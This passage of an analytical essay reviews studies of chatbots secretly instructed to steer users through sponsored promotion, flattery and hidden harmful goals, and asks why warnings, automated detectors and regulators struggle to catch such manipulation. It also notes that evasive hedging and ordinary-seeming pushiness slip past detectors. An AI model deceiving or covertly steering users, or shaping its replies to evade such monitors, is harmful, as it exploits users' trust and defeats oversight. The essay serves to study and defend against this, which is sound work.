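After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. The group's average score of 17.9% is therefore not the share of people who spotted the steering. In fact, 22.3% of the group reported some bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. The average was low mainly because most people noticed no bias.

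Even 22.3% may overstate how many people became suspicious because of the chatbot's behaviour, since some people will suspect any shop of favouring certain products. The published figures imply that about 12% of those who used the search page also reported bias, although they were little better than chance at naming the promoted books. Among people who used the chatbot that hid its intent, the share reporting bias was only slightly higher, at 14.6%.

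Salvi and colleagues also found that the openly persuasive chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. These chatbots added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and often explained why a sponsored book suited the particular reader. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more to play down the other books. The models chose these tactics themselves during each conversation, so this correlation doesn't prove that the tactics caused people's choices.

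If playing down the alternatives does cause much of the effect, it's easy to see why shoppers miss it. A shopper could check every statement about the recommended book and find nothing wrong, because the bias lies in how little the chatbot said about the others. An honest assistant also has to recommend some books more warmly than others. To tell an honest recommendation from a sponsored one, the shopper would need to know what the chatbot would have said without a sponsor.

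The steered shoppers were no less attached to their choices than the other shoppers. When Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 in place of the book, roughly a third of people in each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group. The computer had chosen the sponsored books at random, so they were on average as good as the others, and people lost little by following the chatbot's advice. They might have been more careful with their savings, but the experiment didn't test that.

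In an earlier study, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), a much larger share of people noticed the steering. Participants talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant that secretly favoured one of two products, then made a hypothetical choice between them. About 61% noticed. A one-sided assistant is probably easier to spot when there are only two products to compare, and GPT-4 may have been clumsier than its successors. The steering still worked, as about 36% of people would have chosen the other product if the assistant had favoured it.

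### People who notice and go along anyway

In Werner and colleagues' experiment, the assistant significantly influenced even people who noticed the steering, though less than those who didn't. This suggests that noticing may protect people somewhat, but we can't tell how much, because those who noticed may have been more sceptical to begin with or had more one-sided conversations. A better test is to tell one group about the steering and see whether they behave differently.

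Salvi and colleagues warned one group of people that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled each sponsored book. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower in this group than in a group without the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from nothing to a reduction of about 12 points, and the two groups took part a few weeks apart. More than half of the warned group still chose a sponsored book.

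The researchers suspect that people read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book, not as a reason to doubt the chatbot's arguments. The chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which probably made people less likely to doubt them. After the researchers explained the experiment, people who had seen the labels gave up their books about as often as those who hadn't, so they had apparently learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

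Before chatbots were common, research on web design found a similar gap between noticing manipulation and resisting it. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues showed British respondents ten web interfaces, nine of which contained dark patterns, for 10 to 40 seconds each and asked them to describe anything that might influence them. The researchers then explained the designs and asked respondents how likely they were to be influenced by them. They concluded that awareness didn't give people the ability to resist, although those who were better at recognising the designs also seemed somewhat better able to protect themselves. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a shopping experiment because it relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour.

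Flattery is a harder case than shopping, because the user has to discount a favourable opinion of themselves. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label above the chat, and a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group saw that warning and a statement that such behaviour harms relationships and well-being.

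The plain AI label made no detectable difference. Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The paper's title makes the contrast sound sharper than it is. The warnings had small effects on trust, which fell by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, and on perceived objectivity, which fell by 0.11. People's belief that they were in the right fell only slightly less, by 0.08 and 0.09, though these results could easily be due to chance. The true reductions in that belief could be as large as 0.2, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. A general warning is therefore unlikely to protect people much against flattery, but the warnings may have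 helped a little.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings addressed what people thought of the chatbot, while sycophancy may work through how the chatbot makes them feel. Neither warning reduced participants' sense that the chatbot understood and cared about them. People also tend to believe that biases affect others more than themselves. Someone who feels wronged can easily accept that a chatbot flatters people who are mistaken without suspecting that they are one of them.

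### Warnings that arrive during the conversation

A banner describes a system's general tendency, so users have to work out when it applies. A warning about a particular reply spares them this. The *AI Watchdog* experiment compared such warnings with other forms of help. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of ten manipulative turns. They could use a flag icon to mark any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

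Of the 150 participants, 80% flagged none of the scripted manipulation. Some of them may have suspected something but been too absorbed in planning a holiday to click on a flag. Participants later rated how present dark patterns had been on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average ratings were between 3.1 and 3.6. They seem to have felt unsure about the conversation as a whole without objecting to any particular message.

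In one of the five groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when software detected a dark pattern. The dog named the suspected tactic and asked a question about the reply, and the user could dismiss the warning. People in this group followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group without help. In one scripted turn, for example, the chatbot praised a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those with the dog.

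The warnings didn't make people flag more messages or report more awareness of dark patterns. They may have worked by making people pause before the next decision. Requiring people to write an answer to the dog's question had no clear further benefit. They followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which wasn't significantly different from the results with dismissable warnings or with no help. Advance briefings, a form of inoculation, lowered the figure to about 60%, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from the briefings.

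The warnings might also have put people off good advice. The software gave each person an average of about four alerts on turns scripted as neutral, and the compliance figures cover only the manipulative recommendations. The hotel result is somewhat reassuring, because the people who ignored the chatbot there got a better deal.

Comparisons within the experiment also suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it are different abilities. People who scored higher on a test of telling real news from false flagged slightly more manipulative messages, but they were not significantly less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations. Participants flagged only 4% of the sycophantic turns and followed 77% of the suggestions in them. That 77% can't all be attributed to flattery. The scripted turn contained a compliment followed by a suggestion, and no group received the same suggestion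 without the compliment, so many people may have followed it just because they liked the idea.

The best evidence that noticing manipulation can protect people comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 488 people asked for advice from an AI secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful goal, such as making risky investments. After the AI's third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply. Opening the reply showed the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

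Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how true they thought a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100. People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the view the AI was promoting without the disclosures, but only 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. People given the disclosures also rated the AI as much less ethical and its advice as more biased.

Part of this difference may reflect a wish not to look gullible. People who had just read that a chatbot was pushing them towards a view had good reason to keep their second rating close to their first. The disclosures also lowered people's stated intention to act on the advice, but by less than their opinion of the AI's ethics. This reduction was still far larger than anything Ibrahim and colleagues found.

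One likely reason is that the disclosures were so specific. Smith and colleagues had instructed the AI to plan its tactic and goal before each reply, and they used that plan to produce the disclosures, which exposed its hidden goal. When they had a language model infer the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with the two human judges, who agreed with each other only moderately. Users of a real malicious chatbot would have no access to its plans. The result therefore shows the value of knowing an AI's goal, which is much more than a careful reader could learn from the conversation.

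Even in the group with disclosures, about 40% of people's messages to the AI contained no resistance. People disputed the content of its advice roughly six times as often as they questioned its motives, although the interface repeatedly disclosed those motives. Without these disclosures, people would presumably question a chatbot's motives even less often.

Smith and colleagues also found that trust in AI assistants had fallen in both groups by the end, when everyone knew about the manipulation. People who discover that one assistant has manipulated them may therefore become warier of the next, which would make it harder for benign products to provide cover for malicious ones. But most people in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop didn't discover the manipulation until the researchers told them.

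### How much harm a loss of recognition would do

If legitimate products make people worse at recognising manipulation, the resulting harm depends on how much recognition would have protected them:

increase in people who comply = fall in recognition × protection that recognition gives

The protection from recognising manipulation is how much less often the same people would comply if they recognised it than if they didn't.

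Suppose legitimate products reduce the share of people who recognise a manipulative chatbot from 40% to 20%. If 60% of people comply when they don't recognise the manipulation and 50% comply when they do, overall compliance rises from 56% to 58%, so halving recognition does little harm. But if only 5% comply when they recognise it, compliance rises from 38% to 49%, an increase more than five times as large.

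The experiments on sponsored books and sycophancy labels suggest that flattery and commercial steering are closer to the first case. Knowing about the behaviour protected people only a little, so the cover claim probably exaggerates the harm of failing to notice it. Smith and colleagues' result is closer to the second case, because their participants learned that the AI was working towards a goal that could hurt them.

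A user can recognise a persuasive tactic without realising that a fraudster is using it. Recognising the tactic may not change what they do, since a shopper who knows that a bookshop's chatbot is promoting a novel may sensibly buy it anyway. People who conclude that a chatbot belongs to a fraudster would probably stop replying, though none of these experiments measured this. Cover would therefore do most harm when a tactic might otherwise have led someone to that conclusion. For example, a user who notices that an unfamiliar health chatbot is flattering them may think only that chatbots do that, and miss the fraud.

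The *AI Watchdog* result offers some hope for people who never reach that conclusion, because the dismissable warnings changed participants' choices without making them better at recognizing manipulation. A prompt before a payment might protect someone who still sees nothing wrong with the chatbot, but something would have to detect the right moment to show it.

In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, hiding the chatbot's intent to persuade roughly halved its effect relative to chance, though people still chose a sponsored book about twice as often as chance would predict. This matters for designing norms that malicious systems would be less effective if they followed. It also suggests that a malicious system would benefit most from cover if it could push openly and still seem normal. The openly persuasive chatbot came close: 61% of shoppers chose a sponsored book, and only 22% reported any bias.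 If people come to expect enthusiastic recommendations from every assistant, a fraudster may no longer have to choose between persuading them effectively and escaping suspicion.

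## Why automated detectors and regulators face the same problem

A prompt before a payment could protect someone who sees nothing wrong with a chatbot, but only if software can tell which conversations need one. Unlike a person, software can read every message without getting absorbed in the task or growing used to warnings. But it has to judge a conversation mostly from its wording. If lawful assistants talk like malicious ones, a detector will either raise many false alarms or let malicious systems through.

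### Harmless replies that look manipulative

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well software can find "hidden intentions", meaning covert agendas in a language model's replies. They defined ten categories: strategic vagueness, false authority, excessive caution, invented consensus, unsafe computer code, commercial promotion, political slant, reinforcement of the user's own beliefs, emotional manipulation and disinformation. The test used about 400 replies per category, roughly half of which showed the behaviour.

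The researchers first tried simple classifiers, which classify new replies by their resemblance to labelled training examples. The classifiers did very well on subjects they had been trained on. On other subjects, they often flagged harmless replies that merely shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones. For example, such a classifier may misclassify a factual answer about what right-wing extremists think of immigration as propaganda. The classifiers also missed familiar kinds of manipulation in new contexts. For several categories, their F1 score, which reflects both kinds of error on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.15.

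Language models can take more account of context, so the researchers also used them as judges. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless replies and missed 12% of the manipulative ones when it was told which category of manipulation to look for. Those figures rose to 19% and 20% when it had to look for any kind of manipulation. On this broader task, o3 flagged 3% of the harmless replies but missed 52% of the manipulative ones, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% but flagged 66% of the harmless replies.

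GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, flagged 10% of harmless replies and missed 27% of manipulative ones when it wasn't told what to look for. It raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation. Giving it all ten definitions at once reduced misses to 18% but raised false alarms to 21%.

Some of these false alarms may have been correct. A reply that counted as harmless in one category could contain a different kind of manipulation, and the scoring then penalised a judge for flagging it. Srivastav and colleagues say that this explains only some of the errors. They also read the written reasoning of one judge, QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained manipulative replies away as harmless. Some of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed did much the same.

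Publicly available models sometimes show these behaviours too. In a separate test, Srivastav and colleagues used prompts designed to provoke them, and every model tested produced at least one example in each category. A fraud detector can therefore identify manipulation correctly and still raise a false alarm, because the manipulative system may belong to a lawful company. For a fraud investigator, this is as much a false alarm as flagging a harmless reply that sounds pushy.

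### How rare manipulation swamps a detector

The share of a detector's flags that are correct is its precision. It follows from Bayes' rule:

precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

GPT-5.4 missed 27% of manipulative replies, so it caught 73%. If one reply in 100 were manipulative, then out of 10,000 replies it would correctly flag 73 and wrongly flag 990, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. That share would be about 45% if one reply in ten were manipulative, and 88% in a test where half were. A detector can therefore look good in the laboratory but be nearly useless outside it if manipulative replies are much rarer there.

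When only 1% of replies are manipulative, reducing false alarms would improve GPT-5.4's precision far more than catching more manipulation. If it caught every manipulative reply but still flagged 10% of harmless ones, its precision, the share of flagged replies that are manipulative, would rise only from 7% to 9%. If it instead flagged 1% of harmless replies and caught the same share of manipulative ones as it does now, its precision would rise to about 42%.

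That last figure is an illustration rather than a forecast of what cleaner behaviour by legitimate assistants might achieve. GPT-5.4 flagged 10% of the harmless replies in the study even though they had no planted agenda, so it would probably still make some mistakes if every lawful company stopped flattering and pressuring its users.

The results for each category better show where cleaner behaviour might matter. The table shows GPT-5.4's errors when it wasn't told what to look for, with precision calculated from the formula.

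| Behaviour | Harmless replies flagged | Manipulative replies missed | Precision if 1% of replies are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented consensus | 1% | 7% | 48% |
| Disinformation | 1.5% | 6% | 39% |
| Emotional manipulation | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| Reinforcing the user's beliefs, including by flattery | 12.5% | 40.5% | 5% |
| Commercial promotion | 26.5% | 13.5% | 3% |

GPT-5.4 did much worse at detecting the three behaviours that resemble an ordinary assistant's work. An honest assistant has to recommend products, sympathise with people and sometimes agree with them, but it has little reason to invent a consensus. This pattern fits the claim that benign products can provide cover for malicious ones, although the two highest precision figures are rough because each depends on two or three false alarms.

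The result was more extreme for vague replies. GPT-5.4 flagged no harmless ones, but it caught only one of about 200 that were deliberately evasive. Chatbots hedge so often that evasive hedging may not stand out. The model may also not have classified vagueness as manipulation, since it caught nearly half of the evasive replies once it was told what to look for.

People can do better than this and still raise too many false alarms. In *AI Watchdog*, two of the researchers checked 150 of their chatbot's messages without knowing which ones the script had marked as manipulative. Each found a dark pattern in 88% of the scripted manipulative messages and in 2% of the neutral ones. If 1% of messages were manipulative, about 31% of their flags would be correct. The script's labels were also uncertain, because the chatbot may not always have followed the script, and only 40 of the 51 messages scripted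 as manipulative were confirmed by both researchers. Software may do much worse, as Smith and colleagues found with their text-only classifier.

### Detecting a tactic without measuring its effect

A regulator can't investigate every flagged conversation, so it would help to know which ones changed people's minds most. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing detectors can identify these conversations in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK talk to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden goal, either harmful or beneficial, and others had none. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

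The researchers then applied four published methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, which produced nine scores. Eight did not correlate significantly with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth had a correlation of only 0.137, and it measured how persuasive the conversation was overall, not whether it was manipulative.

Shen and colleagues point out that these methods may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is a different task from predicting its effect. They used GPT-4o for all the scores, so another model might have done better. When they asked four language models to predict the change in belief directly, the correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.46, but the predictions were still wrong by 14 to 17 points on average. People's ratings moved by about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have been about as accurate.

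*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, also found that more manipulative language needn't mean more influence. In one part of the study, participants discussed a public policy with a chatbot. Some chatbots were told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and others were told only to argue for one side. An AI judge found such tactics in 30.3% of replies from the first group and 8.8% from the second. Both groups were more persuasive than static cards listing arguments, but neither group was significantly more persuasive than the other.

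The instructions to manipulate made some difference when people discussed investments or food supplements. But across the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging other groups correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since a chatbot may have used guilt more often on people who were already resisting it.

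A malicious operator may therefore be able to drop some of the tactics that detectors look for without losing much influence. Dropping fear and guilt probably reduces influence less than hiding the purpose of the conversation, which roughly halved the chatbot's effect in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop study. The policy result also suggests that lawful companies could give up some manipulative tactics and remain persuasive.

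These results make transcripts weaker evidence for a regulator. If the law requires proof that manipulation changed someone's decision or caused harm, a transcript full of recognisable tactics doesn't prove either.

### "Ordinary practice" as a defence

Proving intent is no easier. Smith and colleagues note that manipulation by real AI systems more often emerges from training than from deliberate design. OpenAI, for example, could honestly say that it never meant GPT-4o to flatter people. A malicious operator could falsely claim the same about its own chatbot, or say that it only does what other chatbots do.

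Amazon used a version of this second defence in a case where the FTC accused it of using dark patterns to enrol people in Prime, its paid membership, and then making it hard for them to leave. For example, according to the law firm Katten, shoppers on a computer saw a prominent button to join and a much less conspicuous link to continue without joining.

Amazon replied that the FTC was applying an undefined concept to ordinary business practices. It also argued that its disclosures were at least as clear as those of other subscription services and that some customers would inevitably make mistakes, according to Law Commentary's *Amazon Faces FTC in Landmark Trial Over Prime Subscriptions*. MediaPost's *Amazon, FTC Battle Over 'Dark Patterns'* reports that Amazon also complained that the FTC had never identified what Amazon should change to comply. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade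 association, told the court in support of Amazon that most of the alleged dark patterns were benign and ordinary.

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), the judge allowed the case to proceed in May 2024 because a reasonable consumer could misinterpret Amazon's disclosures and cancellation process. In September 2025, he ruled for the FTC on a narrower question. He held that Amazon had violated the plain text of a 2010 law on online subscriptions by collecting people's billing details before disclosing the subscription's terms (MLex, *FTC scores key summary judgment win against Amazon before US 'dark patterns'*, 2025). He could decide this from the order of events, without judging whether a button was manipulative or whether other companies used one like it.

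The dispute over cancelling Amazon Prime went to trial, as Subscription Insider's *Amazon Prime Faces Trial After Judge Rules Subscription Practices Violated Federal Law* (2025) reports. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens* says the outcome would depend on whether jurors thought a "reasonable person" could navigate the website. Amazon then settled for $2.5 billion, so the jury never decided whether the design was acceptable. Truthdig's *The Good and Bad of Amazon’s ‘Dark Patterns’ Settlement* criticises the FTC for giving up the chance to set a precedent that would have helped in later cases.

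The defence didn't protect Amazon from a very large payment, but such outcomes are rare. According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue* (2025), this was only the third time the FTC had obtained civil penalties under the 2010 law. The case also shows why a specific rule is easier to enforce than a general ban on manipulation. A company can't defend itself against a rule about the order of two steps by showing that its competitors are just as pushy. A test based on what a reasonable person would understand is more vulnerable to changing habits, because if confusing cancellation pages become normal, a court might expect reasonable people to know how to use them.

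This defence is of little use to an outright fraudster, because no court will excuse a theft on the grounds that honest companies also send urgent messages. Cover helps fraudsters mainly at an earlier stage, when investigators are deciding which systems to look at. The defence would be more useful to someone selling a real but nearly worthless product, such as a health chatbot that flatters lonely people into buying an expensive subscription.

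Enforcement of a ban on manipulative AI could also fail at the detection stage. Srivastav and colleagues argue that such bans, including the one in the EU's AI Act, assume that someone can reliably detect covert influence, and that current methods can't do so when such influence is rare.

### Evidence beyond the wording

Investigators can follow payments, link accounts and compare many conversations, so they don't have to rely only on what a chatbot writes. Most of this evidence stays useful however pushy lawful assistants become. In the Amazon case, the FTC had internal documents that, according to Truthdig, showed Amazon called its cancellation process the "Iliad Flow", after Homer's long poem. Customers had to go through four pages, six clicks and 15 options to end their membership.

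One strong sign of this kind can make up for a weak detector, just as a demand for a withdrawal fee can make up for a weakened warning sign. Suppose a flag from GPT-5.4 has a 7% chance of being correct, and the chatbot's operator turns out to send customers' money to a recently opened account in a stranger's name. If malicious operators do this 50 times as often as benign ones, and the practice is unrelated to the chatbot's wording, the chance that the flag is correct rises to about 79%.

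Comparing conversations can be even more powerful. Srivastav and colleagues suggest auditing many interactions instead of judging replies one at a time. Suppose an auditor examines 20 conversations from each of 10,000 AI systems, 100 of which are malicious. The auditor's detector flags 73% of conversations with the malicious systems and 10% of those with lawful ones. Because isolated mistakes matter much less over 20 conversations, an auditor who suspects any system with at least eight flagged conversations will catch nearly all the malicious systems and wrongly accuse only about four lawful ones.

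Persistent pushiness by lawful companies doesn't average out in the same way. Suppose that one lawful system in ten is so pushy that the detector flags half its conversations. The same audit would wrongly identify more than 860 lawful systems as suspects, and only about 10% of all suspects would be malicious. Requiring more flagged conversations before treating a system as a suspect would clear many of the lawful ones, but it would also miss some malicious ones. If the pushiest lawful assistants set off the detector as often as malicious systems do, it can't tell them apart, however many conversations it checks. This is the strongest reason to think that less pushy lawful products would help automated detection.

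The auditor also needs access to the conversations. A company that hosts a chatbot may have them, but a scammer can hide them from the auditor by moving the target to an encrypted messaging app. A court can obtain internal documents from Amazon much more easily than from a scam compound in Myanmar. Lawful businesses can also make evidence other than wording less reliable, as British call centres do when they supply inaccurate technical data about their calls.

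Payment trails also usually appear only after the victim has sent money. A bank might still stop the transfer, or at least protect the next victim. But a chatbot that only collects personal details leaves no payment to trace.

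## What makes a norm hard for a malicious system to copy

If lawful companies stopped their assistants from using certain tactics, any system that still used those tactics would stand out. This plan fails if a fraudster can follow the same rules without losing anything. Signalling theory, which economists and biologists developed separately, explains how honest actors can prove their honesty when liars are free to make the same claims.

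In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that employers could learn something from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful for the job, because able people find studying easier. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $100,000, and the effort of earning it feels like a cost of $60,000 to an able worker and $150,000 to a less able one. Only the able worker gains by enrolling, so an employer can infer ability from the degree. Biologists explain some animal behaviour similarly. A gazelle that has seen a predator may leap high into the air instead of just running. A fit gazelle can spare the energy, but a weak one that leapt would be easier to catch.

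For AI assistants, let b be the value to an operator of being trusted. Following a norm costs legitimate operators c_L and malicious ones c_M. The norm separates the two if:

c_L < b < c_M

A norm is hard for a malicious system to copy when legitimate operators gain by following it and malicious ones lose. Such a norm is a separating signal. The difference between the two groups' costs matters more than the size of those costs, since an expensive gesture is useless if fraudsters can afford it too. Politeness fails this test because any operator's language model can produce it easily. A promise to put users first also fails, because an anonymous fraudster can break it without penalty.

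A product warranty is hard for the maker of a bad product to copy if the law enforces it. The maker of an unreliable washing machine has to pay for many more repairs than the maker of a reliable one. A norm for AI similarly needs to be more burdensome for a dishonest operator to follow than for an honest one.

### What a fraudster loses by complying

Both b and c_M can be expressed as shares of the victims a scam would have if nobody cared about the norm. Then b is the share who would leave a chatbot that broke the norm, and c_M is the share the scam would lose by giving up the forbidden tactic.

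The more people rely on a norm, the more a fraudster gains by copying it. Suppose the norm is that chatbots don't use urgency, and a scam would lose 30% of its victims without it. If 20% of the victims would walk away from an urgent chatbot, the fraudster does better to keep the urgency. If 60% would walk away, the fraudster does better to drop it.

A norm that fraudsters copy can still do some good, since in this example the scam loses 30% of its victims by complying. But the loss can't be greater than that, however well the public knows the rule, because a fraudster can always choose to comply. The norm may even do harm if people take compliance as proof of honesty and trust the scam more. The best norms therefore forbid things that a fraud can hardly work without.

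A rule against creating urgency is hard for only some scammers to follow. A fraudster who wants payment today needs the victim to act before a relative or a bank steps in. A romance scammer can wait for months, and a chatbot that collects personal details may not need to hurry anyone. The rule would also need an exception for real deadlines, such as the last appointment of the day, and a fraudster could exploit that exception by inventing a deadline. A narrower rule might let an assistant mention a deadline once but not keep repeating it.

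Barring assistants from discouraging outside advice would probably be more effective, because the effect of that advice on a product depends on what the outsider finds. A pharmacist who looks into a real sleep medication may confirm that it is suitable, while a friend who looks into a fake investment site may end the scam. A stronger rule would require assistants to recommend an independent check before any large payment, so a scammer who complied would risk losing the victim each time. The user would have to choose the adviser, though, because a fraudster could otherwise supply a fake one.

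Banks can impose a similar pause without the fraudster's cooperation. National Australia Bank reports that over 15 months, customers abandoned more than A$100 million of payments after seeing alerts in its app or online banking (NAB, 2024). Some of those payments may have been legitimate, and some customers may have paid another way, so the total doesn't measure how much fraud the alerts prevented.

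Lawful assistants would lose little by never asking for secrecy, except in rare cases such as planning a surprise party. This norm would hinder a scam less than a rule on outside advice would, because a fraudster can isolate someone without mentioning secrecy, for instance by hinting that their family wouldn't understand.

Compulsory disclosure of sponsorship has a different weakness, because users can tell when a chatbot is rushing them but not when it is hiding a sponsor. A fraudster can therefore break the rule and look just like an assistant with no sponsor. The rule may still be useful against a lawful company whose contracts a regulator can inspect, but it gives users no way to recognise a malicious system.

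### Whether malicious systems need the forbidden tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether psychological tactics make a manipulative chatbot more effective. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

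One version of the chatbot tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, including charm, guilt and urgency.

| Type of decision | Helpful chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
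| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, including 35.8% for the helpful chatbot, but the gap is large in both sets of figures. The list of tactics had no detectable effect on how often people switched. It was associated with somewhat larger changes in people's ratings of the products, and with smaller changes in the emotional scenarios.

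The list of textbook tactics may also have made the chatbot's hidden goal easier to notice. In their comments on the purchases, 28.9% of people who had talked to the version with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the version with only a hidden goal. These percentages probably represent about 11 and five people, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a fraudster might do better without the tactics.

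This is weaker evidence against behavioural norms than it seems. The researchers had told the version without the list to consider each person's vulnerabilities and personality, and nothing stopped it from flattering or frightening people. The experiment therefore compares a chatbot that improvised its tactics with one that also had a list to choose from. It can't show how much a chatbot would lose if it had to avoid such tactics.

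Although urgency was on the list, the chatbot used it in only 3.0% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional problems. It tried to make people feel good far more often, in 29.8% and 45.8% of replies respectively. A ban on urgency would hardly have affected it. But participants were making imaginary choices, and a fraudster who needs a bank transfer before the victim talks to family has more reason to use urgency.

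In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot lost about half its advantage when it hid its intent. If a scam lost as much by complying with a norm of fairness, the fraudster would start to comply once more than about half of victims walked away from open persuasion. The comparison is loose, however, because a chatbot that conceals its bias is not following such a norm.

Research on political persuasion suggests that much of AI's influence doesn't depend on emotional tactics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation could account for much of AI's advantage over human persuaders. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive. This is a statistical association, and persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways.

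*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) studied the same relationship with a stronger method. The researchers randomly assigned different instructions to the chatbot, then compared the average number of claims each set produced with people's attitudes afterwards. Random assignment rules out the possibility that more easily persuaded people drew out more claims. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of the claims, because instructions that produce more of them may also change the chatbot's tone.

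If persuasion depends mostly on information, a norm against guilt and flattery would still let a malicious system use its most effective method. Limiting the number of claims would be no better, since it would also make honest assistants less useful. But these studies measured opinions. A fraudster also has to get money or personal data from the victim, and has fewer ways to do that than to argue. Rules about payments, outside checks and moves to other apps should therefore hinder scams more than rules about emotional tone.

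### Bank text messages without links

Banks in Singapore and Australia have tried a norm of this kind by not sending customers links in texts. Fraudsters often send a text in a bank's name with a link to a fake login page. If the bank never sends links, it loses only a little convenience, but a fraudster must either include a link and reveal the scam or find a less convenient way to get the customer's password.

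Fraudsters sent fake alerts that appeared to come from the official text channel of the Singaporean bank OCBC. At least 469 customers together lost at least S$8.5 million, according to Malay Mail (2022). In response, Singapore's central bank (MAS) and banking association (ABS) announced in a joint statement on 19 January that banks would remove clickable links from emails and texts to retail customers within two weeks (MAS and ABS, 2022).

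Removing the links did not end scams by text. A year later, on 31 January 2023, Singapore required organisations to register the sender names that appear on their texts. Phones now show messages from unregistered names as "Likely-SCAM". IMDA's *Annex B*, a summary of anti-scam measures from Singapore's telecoms regulator, reports that text scam cases fell by 70% in the three months after registration became compulsory. A fall that large means many text scams had continued after the banks' change, although some probably imitated other organisations. Phone companies were also filtering scam texts by then, so registration may not account for the whole fall.

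More recent totals are even harder to connect to any one measure. The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026) reports that scam cases fell from 51,501 in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025. Over the same period, cases in which fraudsters impersonated government officials rose by 123.6%. Some fraudsters may have switched from impersonating banks to impersonating officials as banks became harder to imitate, but the totals can't establish that.

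National Australia Bank announced in July 2023 that it would remove links from unexpected texts. iTnews' *NAB removes links from text messages* reports that the bank's chief executive, Ross McEwan, wanted customers to know easily whether a message was legitimate. Between 2023 and 2024, losses to scams that impersonated the bank fell by 65% and reports of them by 45%, according to NAB (2025). The bank credits both the removal of links and its work with phone companies to keep criminals out of its numbers and message threads, but it published no figures that separate the effects of the two.

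The fraudsters' response fits the theory. NAB found that they had moved from texts with links to pop-up messages that urge people to ring a number, so some of them now follow the rule against links. This probably takes them more work, because somebody has to answer the phone, whereas a fake web page can deceive thousands of victims at once. An AI that could hold the phone conversation would reduce that work and make the norm less valuable.

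### The browser padlock

For years, web browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any site that encrypted its connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading what a user types, but a criminal who runs the site can still read it. Many people nevertheless took the padlock to mean that a site was trustworthy.

In late 2016, about 5% of phishing sites displayed the browser padlock. Two years later the figure was 49%, according to Richard Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock*. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2021) from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, put it at 83% by early 2021. A site needs a digital certificate to get the padlock. Some providers had begun to give away a basic type that requires only control of the web address, so the cost to criminals, c_M, had fallen almost to nothing. This basic type made up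 94.5% of the certificates on phishing sites.

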